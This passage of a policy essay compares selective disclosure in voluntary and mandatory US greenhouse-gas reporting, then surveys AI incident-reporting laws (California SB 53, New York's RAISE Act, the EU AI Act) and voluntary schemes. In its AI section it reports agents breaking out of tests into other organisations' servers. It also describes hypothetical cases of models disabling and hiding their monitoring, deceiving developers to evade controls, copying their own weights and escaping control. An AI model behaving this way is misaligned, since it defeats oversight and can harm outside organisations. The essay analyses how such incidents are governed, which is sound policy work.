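| What the company reports | No penalty, managers learn 50 percent of results | Expected penalty of 1, managers learn 50 percent | Expected penalty of 1, managers learn 90 percent |
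|---|---|---|---|
| The success only | **1.67** | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both results | 1.00 | **1.00** | **1.00** |
| Nothing | 1.33 | **1.27** | 0.57 |

Without a penalty, the company reports only its success. With the penalty, its best choice is to say nothing, which is worth 1.27 because outsiders already expected it to do well and think its managers may not have heard the results yet. So the penalty prevents the misleading report, but the public loses a true report of the success and still doesn't hear about the failure.

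In the last column, managers nearly always know the results, so silence looks suspicious and the company does best by reporting both. Better information wouldn't be enough without the penalty, because the same company would get about 1.29 from reporting only its success, compared with 1.00 from reporting both.

When the expected penalty is at least as large as the difference between a success and a failure, Lyon and Maxwell's dividing line is:

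chance of success = 1 ÷ (2 − chance that managers know a result)

A company with mixed results discloses both the good and the bad if its chance of success is below a threshold, and stays silent if it is above. The threshold is 67 percent if managers learn half of the results and 91 percent if they learn nine-tenths. Critics therefore get more disclosure by targeting companies with poor prospects and well-informed managers. But a company that knows only of failures stays silent in every version of the model, because the activist punishes only misleading reports.

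In Lyon and Maxwell's model, companies have little reason to collect better information about their environmental performance on their own. A manager who learns of a failure would prefer not to have a monitoring system, because having one makes a claim of ignorance less believable. This incentive to stay ignorant is probably weaker in real companies, because monitoring has benefits that the model leaves out, such as catching problems before they become expensive. Still, Lyon and Maxwell saw the incentive as a reason for governments to encourage environmental management systems.

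Selective disclosure is also hard to punish later. Once the results are public, outsiders can see that an activity failed, but not whether the managers knew this when they reported. Someone has to establish that separately, for example by auditing the company when it reports.

Some evidence suggests that scrutiny makes companies with environmental risks say more. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study which found that oil companies, on average, doubled the space their annual reports gave to environmental issues after the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill. That fits the model, although a longer environmental section doesn't necessarily contain more bad news.

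### Why some companies hide good news

Many of the utilities in Kim and Lyon's follow-up study understated their emissions reductions, so companies don't always want to look as green as possible. Kim and Lyon call this "brownwash", as opposed to greenwash, and attribute it to companies having more than one audience.

Regulators and local residents may welcome emissions cuts, but shareholders may wonder what the cuts cost. Kim and Lyon cite research finding that share prices fell by about 1 percent when companies announced voluntary reductions or said they had joined EPA's Climate Leaders. A large emissions cut is bad news to an investor who dislikes the expense, so a company that plays it down is doing much the same thing as one that hides a rise in emissions from environmentalists.

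Kim and Lyon expected growing utilities to exaggerate, because they need permits for new and modified plants and want regulators' support. They expected utilities in deregulated states to be modest, because they no longer had a regulator guaranteeing them a fair return and had to worry more about investors. The data supported both predictions. Less profitable utilities in deregulated states also tended to under-report more.

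Outside scrutiny reduced both kinds of error. Kim and Lyon estimated that in a state with no members of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, one extra percent of growth led to 63 percent more exaggeration. In a state with average membership, about 1.7 per thousand residents, the figure was 23 percent. Scrutiny also reduced the effect of low profits on modesty, though the evidence for this was weaker.

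The link between growth and exaggeration may be partly arithmetic. As a growing utility's total emissions rise, the gap between that total and the reduction it accurately reports from a project widens, even if the utility isn't thinking about regulators. A shrinking utility can appear to understate its reductions for the opposite reason. Kim and Lyon control for changes in emissions, which should remove some of this effect but perhaps not all of it. Arithmetic doesn't as easily explain why the link is weaker in states with more Sierra Club members.

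Kim and Cheng (2024) note in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* that recent research has found exceptions to the idea that companies with poor records hide them. They find support for an explanation based on whether the information is financially important.

### Which assumptions fit the emissions record

Evidence from emissions reporting supports the assumption that companies mislead mainly by choosing which true facts to report. It gives much less support to the idea that readers penalize companies for staying silent.

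Electric utilities knew how much fuel they burned, and outsiders could be sure of this because utilities had to file the figures with a federal regulator. In Dye's model q would be close to 1, so the model predicts that almost every utility would disclose its total emissions. Calculating a total can't have cost much either, since the utilities already had the fuel data. Yet some very large utilities reported only projects.

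The most likely explanation is that few readers assumed the worst about a missing total, or that those who did couldn't penalize the company for it. The registry's rules also gave every company an innocent explanation for leaving the total out. But a utility might also have feared that publishing a large total would invite regulation, which would be a disclosure cost in Verrecchia's sense. The reports don't show which of these mattered more.

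Dye's explanation is more plausible outside the power industry, where many companies had no comparable fuel filings and some had probably never added up their emissions. Nobody seems to have measured how many of these companies knew their totals and withheld them, so this is a guess.

The evidence on punishment is also indirect. Utilities under more pressure from environmental groups were less likely to join 1605(b), as would be expected if they preferred silence to being accused of greenwash. Kim and Lyon add that the utilities that stayed out were more likely to be shrinking, so some of them did not report real reductions. But none of the voluntary schemes fined a company for selective reporting. The nearest thing to a penalty was the loss of official recognition under the 2006 rules, and too much else changed at the same time to isolate its effect.

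None of these schemes required companies to measure their emissions while letting them choose whether to report the results. Climate Leaders came closest, because it made companies measure all their emissions, but they also had to send EPA the total. Its record therefore doesn't show what they would have done with a bad number if they had been free to withhold it.

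## What changed when emissions reporting became mandatory?

Since 2010, EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program has required large emitters to calculate and report their emissions every year. Coverage rose to several times that of any voluntary registry, and power plants seem to have become somewhat cleaner once their figures were easy to look up. But many of the figures are still estimates, and those for methane were probably too low. EPA has been trying to end most of the program since September 2025.

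### Who has to report, and what they send

The program mostly applies to individual facilities, not companies. According to EPA's *What is the GHGRP?*, a power station, refinery or cement works generally has to report if it emits more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Companies that supply fuels and industrial gases report what their products would emit if customers burned or released them. Sites that inject large amounts of carbon dioxide underground also have to report.

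To stop reporting, a facility must keep its emissions below 25,000 tonnes a year for five years in a row, or below 15,000 for three. It must start reporting again if its emissions climb back over the threshold.

These rules removed two of the choices that had made 1605(b) reports hard to interpret. A utility with four large coal plants has to report on all four, not just the one with the new boiler. And facilities report emissions instead of reductions, so they have no baseline to choose.

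The regulations set out how to calculate emissions, but reporters can still usually choose from several approved methods, and can switch methods from one year to the next or even within a year. Some changes in a facility's reported emissions may therefore come from switching methods.

Each reporter certifies its own data, and EPA then checks them. Software flags likely errors, and the reporter must explain each flagged figure or correct and resubmit it. EPA also audits some sites in person. It considered requiring outside verifiers but decided against it. EPA's *How will emissions data be verified?* argues that the agency's own reviews would be consistent and impartial, and that this approach was the best way to get data for 2010, which many commenters had said was important.

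The electronic review resembles the old desk review of 1605(b) reports, but EPA's reviewers can tell when a source is missing because the regulations specify which sources a facility must include.

EPA publishes the results every autumn, apart from confidential business information. Anyone can find a nearby plant on an online map and compare it with similar plants elsewhere.

### How much of the country's emissions the program covers

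About 8,200 facilities, suppliers and injection sites report each year, according to a February 2026 rule in the Federal Register. EPA puts the facilities' direct emissions at about 3 billion tonnes, or half of the national total. Including the suppliers raises coverage to between 85 and 90 percent. Entity-level reports under the voluntary 1605(b) program covered about 13 percent of the national total for 2004.

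The fairest comparison is between 50 percent and 13 percent, since both figures count direct emissions. The higher figure for the mandatory program also includes emissions such as those from petrol that a refinery sells and drivers burn. Including these helps to account for the country's emissions but does not show who is reducing them. The higher figure still leaves out agriculture and many small sources.

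The program also doesn't give a complete emissions total for any company. EPA collects the names of parent companies, so a reader can add up the emissions from a utility's large plants, which is far more than 1605(b) offered for American Electric Power. But the sum leaves out plants below the reporting threshold. Climate Leaders required company-wide totals until EPA closed it.

### Did publishing the data make power plants cleaner?

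The program doesn't require anyone to cut emissions, so any effect on them has to come from the reporting itself. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, looked for one in the electricity industry, where figures exist for plants of all sizes from both before and after 2010. ("CSR" stands for corporate social responsibility.)

Power plants already had to report their emissions to the government, and the data were public but took a lot of work to find and clean. So Yang and colleagues measured the effect of making existing information more prominent. Publishing entirely new information could have a different effect.

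They compared plants in the program with plants outside it, before and after it began. Suppose that the covered plants' emissions per megawatt-hour fell by 10 percent and the exempt plants' by 3 percent. Whatever caused the 3 percent, such as better technology, presumably affected both groups, so the estimated effect of the program is the difference:

10 − 3 = 7 percent

This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the program. Yang and colleagues found that the two groups' emission rates had generally followed similar trends before 2010.

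The main sample has 2,055 plants that burn coal, oil or gas, with data for nine of the years from 2004 to 2018. These are the results for emissions per megawatt-hour.

| Comparison | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Covered plants, main estimate | −7.1 percent |
| Covered plants, range across other tests | about −4 to −11 percent |
| Covered plants with publicly traded owners | −10 percent |
| Covered plants with owners in the S&P 500 | −11 percent |
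| Exempt plants whose owners also have covered plants | +25 to +56 percent |

The smallest reductions, around 4 percent, appear when the researchers calculate emissions from fuel records instead of using plants' reported figures. The larger fall at publicly traded companies suggests that shareholders were paying attention. *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*, a later summary by one of the researchers (Muller, 2024), gives 14 percent for S&P 500 companies, so the exact size of that effect is uncertain.

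Some of the fall came from plants switching fuels. The odds that a plant switched its main fuel after 2010 were 55 percent higher if the program covered it, and the difference was much larger among plants that had burned coal or oil.

This is also where the study is most open to doubt, because natural gas became cheap relative to coal during these years, which gave coal plants a reason to switch whether or not they had to report. Yang and colleagues reply that the 25,000-tonne threshold is arbitrary, so cheap gas shouldn't affect plants just above it more than plants just below it.

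That would be a strong answer if most of the plants were near the threshold. At the sample's average emission rate of 2,044 pounds (0.927 tonnes) per megawatt-hour, a plant reaches it with this much electricity:

25,000 ÷ 0.927 ≈ 27,000 megawatt-hours

The average plant in the sample generated about 1.3 million, nearly 50 times as much. So the study mostly compares large plants with very small ones, and cheap gas could easily have affected them differently. The program probably had some effect, but I'm wary of treating 7 percent as a precise estimate.

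### Where the emissions went

The most worrying result is in the last row of the table. Companies with plants on both sides of the threshold cut emission rates at plants that had to report and raised them at plants that didn't. Economists call this leakage. The theoretical paper *Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions* also concludes that mandatory disclosure causes leakage.

In the version of the study published in the *Journal of Accounting, Auditing & Finance*, Yang, Muller and Liang report that the 7 percent reduction "no longer holds at the firm level," which they attribute to companies moving emissions between their plants.

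It's hard to see how leakage alone could cancel the whole reduction. Imagine a company with one covered plant that emits 1 million tonnes a year and one exempt plant that emits 15,000. If both keep generating the same amount of electricity, and their emission rates change by the amounts in the table, the results are:

- covered plant: 1,000,000 × 0.07 = 70,000 tonnes less
- exempt plant: 15,000 × 0.56 = 8,400 tonnes more

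Even at the largest estimate, leakage offsets only about an eighth of the cut. The exempt plant would now emit 23,400 tonnes, so the company couldn't run it many more hours a year without crossing the reporting threshold.

Two other explanations are possible. The main estimate gives each plant equal weight, so the largest ones may have improved by less than 7 percent. The comparison group was also small. In the 2021 working paper, 93 percent of the 744 yearly company observations came from companies with at least one covered plant, leaving only about 50 from companies with none. If the published version used a similar sample, it could have missed a real reduction.

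Research on other industries is also mixed. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2019) found that industrial facilities cut their total emissions by 7.9 percent after EPA published the data. Tomar thinks managers compared their emissions with their competitors' and worried about future climate laws. However, Yang and colleagues point out that Tomar's comparison group was in Canada, under different reporting rules, and that the study had only one year of data from before publication.

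Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies in the program improved their carbon intensity more than other companies did, but did not reduce their total emissions more. Matisoff found something similar for voluntary reporting to CDP.

Measuring emissions without disclosing them did not seem to reduce them, which may be Tomar's most useful finding. Facilities had to collect data during 2010, before anyone could see the results, and the reductions came after publication. This fits Matisoff's finding that state reporting laws, whose data were harder to get, had no effect. So requiring companies to measure and report their emissions may not be enough if hardly anyone will see the reports.

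Lowering or abolishing the reporting threshold would reduce leakage, and Muller recommends making the reporting rules as broad as possible. Small plants that contribute little to the national total would have more paperwork, but companies would have fewer places to move their emissions.

### Why a methane report can follow the rules and still be too low

A company can work out a boiler's carbon dioxide emissions from its fuel bills. But methane from oil and gas production often escapes through leaks and vents, so the company may have no bill or meter reading to show how much escaped.

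One common solution is an emission factor, an average leak rate for a type of equipment. Suppose the factor for a valve is 0.1 tonnes a year and a site has 1,000 valves:

1,000 × 0.1 = 100 tonnes

Suppose a hatch on a storage tank sticks open and releases another 300 tonnes. If the rules don't cover hatches, the company still reports 100 tonnes. It has followed the prescribed method, and EPA's software has no basis for flagging the figure.

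EPA revised its oil and gas rules in May 2024 to "address gaps" in reporting, according to its *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting*. Most of the changes apply to emissions from 2025 onwards.

People in the industry expected the new methods to produce higher reported emissions. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes a private trade group meeting in 2023 where an energy analyst predicted a "major PR headache" and asked how companies would explain the change to their investors. In 2025, a consultant thought some companies' reported methane could rise to between four and ten times its previous level. In spring 2026, another consultant expected an increase of about 16 percent. EQT, a large gas producer, has since cited the revised rule as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025.

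Santarsiero's article appeared in DeSmog, an outlet that campaigns against the fossil fuel industry, but it draws partly on documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. The forecasts are also compatible, since a few companies could see very large increases while most see small ones. If 16 percent is right for the industry as a whole, the old methods captured this share of what the new ones would:

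1 ÷ 1.16 ≈ 86 percent

Neither figure comes from measuring methane in the air, so the new estimates could still be too low, or too high for some sites. But the old totals were probably incomplete, because the industry's own advisers say that previously unreported emissions will now appear.

For a while, a method that produced higher estimates could also have cost companies more, because a 2022 law required EPA to charge oil and gas facilities for some of their methane, starting with 2024 emissions. Congress overturned EPA's rule for the charge in March 2025 and then postponed the charge until 2034. Companies kept lobbying against the new methods afterward, which suggests they also cared how the published figures would look.

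### The attempt to end the program

In September 2025 EPA proposed to permanently end reporting for local gas distribution and for every source category outside oil and gas. The rest of the oil and gas industry would not have to report again until 2034.

EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) argues that the agency never had a clear plan to use much of this data for the purposes the Clean Air Act allows. It also concludes that no statute requires the reporting, except for the parts of the oil and gas industry that will owe the methane charge from 2034. Besides these legal reasons, it gives a practical one, the cost to companies.

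EPA has also said that the program "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment," as quoted by ESG Post. The program doesn't require emissions cuts, but the studies of power plants and factories suggest that it led to some, although they disagree about how much.

The repeal proposal has been unfinished for fourteen months, and the delay has already interrupted data collection. Facilities originally had to report their 2025 emissions by 31 March 2026. The National Association of Manufacturers asked for more time, according to its *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program’s Future*, and in February EPA moved the deadline to 30 October. Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* that the agency expected to finish the repeal by then.

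On 8 October EPA issued an interim final rule that moved the reporting deadline again, to 10 March 2027. EPA (2026) said it needs more time to consider comments on the repeal, and that companies should be able to benefit from any changes it makes for 2025.

So companies are still legally required to report, but the 2025 figures will arrive almost a year late, if at all. Those figures would be the first under most of the new methane rules, so the delay also postpones the best chance to see how much the old methods missed. If EPA changes nothing else, reports for 2026 will be due on 31 March 2027, only three weeks after those for 2025.

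### Who wants to keep it

Many companies that have to report don't want the program to disappear. Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, a law firm's summary, mentions many industry comments in favour of keeping at least part of it. By contrast, nobody commented when the Energy Information Administration asked about renewing the 1605(b) form in 2010.

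Oil and gas companies were among those that publicly asked EPA to preserve the program, but they privately lobbied for weaker methane rules. Edward Maibach, a climate communication researcher quoted by Santarsiero, thinks these companies will always prefer weak rules they already comply with to no rules, because opposing all rules would make them look untrustworthy.

That may be part of it, but there are less cynical reasons too. A company that has spent 15 years building a reporting system gets some value from a federal figure that investors and customers recognise. Without federal reporting, it might face a different form in every state, and some states are already expanding their own requirements. The same company may still want its methane figure to be as low as possible.

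Other users now rely on the data. EPA has used them to compile the national emissions inventory, and cities and states can use them to find large emitters and design policies. *Beyond Climate Policy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that ending the program would have effects well beyond climate policy.

These users make the program harder to abolish, but they can't keep it running by themselves. The mandatory program has lasted longer under pressure than 1605(b), which was suspended with just a short notice. To repeal the mandatory program, EPA has to propose the change, take comments and justify its decision, and opponents can challenge the result in court. But EPA has delayed a year of data just by moving the deadline.

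The oil and gas reporting that Congress tied to the methane charge in 2022 is, on paper, the most secure part of the program. EPA accepts that it can't permanently abolish this reporting. But Congress changed the date of the charge in 2025, and EPA is using the new date to justify suspending the reports until 2034.

EPA notes in its proposal that all other companies could keep collecting emissions data voluntarily. They could also choose which figures to publish.

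## What must AI developers report, and what is left to their choice?

American law requires AI developers to report very few incidents. Three states have reporting laws, but only California's is already in force, and it mostly covers events in which someone has died or been injured. New York and Illinois will apply nearly the same definition from January 2027. The European Union's definition is wider, but lawyers disagree about how much it covers. In 2026 several AI agents broke out of their tests and into other organisations' computers. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), none of these breakouts clearly met the American definition, so the developers could largely decide what to disclose.

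### The main laws side by side

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. The EU's AI Act sets a general duty to report, and a code of practice from 2025 adds deadlines for developers that choose to sign it.

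| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they must report | "Critical safety incidents" | Essentially the same | "Serious incidents" |
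| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows or reasonably believes one happened | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| What officials must publish or pass on | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 | No summary required |
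| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both states also require developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This shorter deadline applies only to events that qualify as critical safety incidents, so a dangerous near miss doesn't trigger it by itself.

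The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ count the calculations a computer performs during training. California includes any later fine-tuning. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training run and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning afterwards, the model is covered:

(8 × 10²⁵) + (3 × 10²⁵) = 1.1 × 10²⁶

Computing power is easy to define but is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object that it doesn't reflect how much autonomy a model has or which tools it can use. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. California encourages developers to report incidents with models below the computing threshold but doesn't require it.

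California requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but the civil penalty applies only to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting their affiliates. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the same limit on New York's penalties. A smaller developer that hides an incident would break the law in either state without risking these penalties.

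The fines are also small for the companies that do risk them. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year earns California's maximum penalty in about ten minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be:

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

The fine is probably not the main deterrent in California, since a lawsuit by the attorney general would also be embarrassing. But the attorney general has to learn about an unreported incident before suing over it.

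New York's reporting deadline is shorter than California's, and it can also start earlier. Suppose engineers find strange entries in a model's logs on Monday and need six weeks to work out what happened. New York's 72 hours begin once the known facts support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident occurred, which could be that Monday. California's 15 days begin when the developer "discovers" the incident. The statute doesn't define discovery, so a developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended.

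New York will also know which large companies are supposed to report. Under the statute, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years. They must also pay a "required share", presumably of the office's running costs. Both requirements are sensible precautions, because the 1605(b) registry never had a list of emitters and closed when its budget was cut.

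DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT can also write regulations. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets it consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident, so New York could add reporting requirements without a new statute.

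### How bad an incident has to be

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or bodily injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

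A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

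The table below shows roughly how the definitions apply to some invented events. New York's definitions should give results close to California's. The last column uses the voluntary federal guidance on AI agents from October 2026.

| Event | California | European Union | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent under test breaks into another company's server, and nobody is hurt | Probably not reportable | Disputed | Control incident |
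| A network block stops a similar agent before it gets out | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | Near miss |
| During ordinary internal work, a model switches off its monitoring and hides this | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not reportable | Control incident |
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Not reportable | Reportable under the code | Ordinary cybersecurity incident |
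| A model escapes its developer's control and injures one worker | Reportable | Reportable if the injury is serious | Control incident |
| A poisoner kills ten people with a model's expert help | Probably not reportable | Reportable | Neither, because a person directed it |

California's reporting thresholds are uneven. A developer must report an injury to a single worker if it lost control of the model, but it probably doesn't have to report ten deaths from deliberate misuse, because the definition of catastrophic risk starts at harm to more than 50 people.

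California's rule on stolen weights is stranger, because it requires a report only after someone has been hurt and the injury has been connected to the theft. By then it is too late for the state to prevent the harm. A developer can't take back weights that someone has copied, and the thief might not use them to hurt anyone for years.

A threshold this high mostly produces reports about disasters that officials would have heard about anyway. There is still a reasonable argument for a narrow definition. A broad definition could overwhelm a small state office with reports of agents that opened the wrong file, and developers would spend time on paperwork for events that didn't matter. SB 53's legislative findings also stress that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies.

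SB 53 requires state officials to review its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend changes. It doesn't require them to review its definition of a critical safety incident.

### Training, testing and internal use

California's law doesn't exempt unreleased models. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a large enough model, and the incident form includes a question about whether the event was "associated with internal use". If a model injures someone during a test, the developer has to report it.

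Most events inside a laboratory are excluded because they hurt nobody. Only the deception category covers events that hurt nobody, so a near miss can count only under that category. Its exception for tests designed to provoke deception makes sense, because developers would have a reason to test less if every deception they found became a legal incident. But the exception doesn't cover a model that deceives its developer during a test of something else, such as its hacking skills.

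The harder problem is deciding whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer makes that decision first, using logs that nobody else has. If it honestly concludes that the risk hardly changed, it doesn't need to report, and the state will probably never see the evidence. Companies in the 1605(b) registry could decide which emissions belonged to them. SB 53 defines the events an AI developer has to report, but the developer still has a lot of influence over which events meet the definition.

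SB 53 has two rules that could reduce this problem. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the attorney general before anyone is injured, and the developer may not retaliate. Still, developers write the summaries themselves, and SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job involves these risks, so others must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

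Developers also can't report incidents they don't notice. SB 53 gives large developers a limited duty to look for critical safety incidents, because they must describe how they identify such incidents and then follow that description. The law doesn't require them to report that they had no incidents, so when a company reports nothing, officials can't tell whether it had none, missed them or decided they didn't count.

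### The wider European definition

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. These are incidents that lead to death, violations of fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property, or the environment. The definition does not require a minimum of 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

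It still fits breakouts poorly. An agent that breaks into a server and copies some files may not have caused any of those harms. Fischer and Presta note that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report one such intrusion in July 2026, although it did. The AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, which could settle the question. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

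The code of practice is clearer. Developers that sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of the company, within five days. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out. A company that doesn't sign must still report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the definition of a serious incident may or may not include breakouts.

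### Who can read the reports

California exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and employee reports from its public records law. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. New York exempts its reports from its Freedom of Information Law.

California's law exempts the whole report, whatever it contains, because the legislature thought a report could help an attacker or disrupt the response to an incident. That's plausible for a report that explains how an agent got through a firewall, but much less so for the date of an injury and the name of the company.

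Each state must instead send the governor and the legislature an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information". California's duty begins on 1 January 2027. If no developer has had a qualifying incident, the first report could be nearly empty, and readers won't learn how many breakouts occurred.

California's SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how developers manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that discloses selectively might therefore violate SB 53 even if everything it says is true, whereas the 1605(b) rules banned only false reports. But the ban doesn't require a company to disclose anything, and it doesn't cover statements on other subjects.

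The chapter itself gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer's logs. The office must review incident reports from developers and may review reports from the public, so someone harmed by a model can provide a second account. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents California's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence while empowering the government to check it. For incidents, disclosure is much better developed than the government's power to check.

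### Other American laws that could apply

No federal law deals specifically with AI incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, September 2026) reviews the general laws that might apply to them. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data they have exposed, although the details vary. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceiving consumers about the safety of its products.

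These laws leave out much of what makes AI incidents unusual. An agent's break-in may expose no personal data and be too small to affect a large company's finances. A developer that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public if there was no breach and no harm to customers or investors. Federal hacking law also fits poorly, because prosecutors must prove that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without permission, and it is hard to say who had that intention when an agent acted on its own.

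### What developers have agreed to do voluntarily

The most detailed voluntary scheme comes from the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. They published their guidance on AI agents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, on 16 October 2026. The last three of its ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

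The guidance's definition of a control incident doesn't require harm to outsiders, so it includes the events that the state laws mostly miss, whether they happen in development, evaluation or use. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders and misuse of physical equipment. According to Hoefer, the guidance also creates channels for sharing near misses with the three agencies.

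However, each developer sets its own criteria and severity scores. The agencies list severity scoring as an area for future work, so for now two companies could reasonably rate the same breakout differently. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May workshop with more than 400 participants, also leaves information sharing and the division of responsibilities to future work.

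State law could make some federal guidance binding. California can designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer may then choose to follow that document instead of the state's reporting rules, but breaking it then violates state law. The federal document doesn't have to provide for any report to California. New York has a similar option but would still get copies of the reports, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* (2026).

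Companies have also made their own promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. OpenAI apologised for how it handled a breach of an Australian government website and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

California can enforce some promises of this kind. A large developer has to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and can be fined if it doesn't. If a framework included a promise to disclose near misses, breaking that promise would presumably be a violation. But this also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. A company can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

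Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

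### A request that is hard to refuse

The White House has gone further than the voluntary guidance. In October its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI companies must disclose any incident with their models immediately and repair the damage quickly, according to Hoefer. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a reporting process that will cover breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force is also interested in jailbreaks, where a user tricks a model into ignoring its limits, although the agencies' definition of a control incident excludes them.

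The task force said "must", but none of the federal laws that Merken and Scarcella describe would generally require a developer to report an incident that harmed nobody, so legally this is a request. Thousands of large companies ignored the invitation to report to 1605(b) without consequences, but an AI developer may want government contracts and has to worry about export rules and future regulation. It could decide that refusing the White House is too risky even if no official threatens it.

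Voluntary schemes, statutes and informal demands differ in what happens to a company that refuses. Under a voluntary scheme, it loses at most some publicity or official recognition. Under a statute, it faces a penalty that the legislature set in advance, and it can defend itself in court. If the demand is informal, nobody outside the government knows what the consequence would be, and officials may not know either.

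That uncertainty could get more companies to report than the 1605(b) registry did, and sooner than a new law could. It is less likely to produce comparable reports. "Immediately" doesn't specify a deadline in hours, and until Michael's process is ready, each company has to guess which incidents officials want to hear about. A company might report everything to be safe, or only what it expects a journalist to find. A later administration could also drop the demand without repealing anything.

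### What Congress might add

One federal bill would fill the largest gap in the state laws. It would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm.

Three broader proposals would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the most relevant to incident reporting. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could give officials a source of information other than the companies' own reports. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That might make developers more careful, but it would also give them a financial reason not to report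 frankly. Congress has passed none of these proposals, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

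## How complete has AI incident disclosure been so far?

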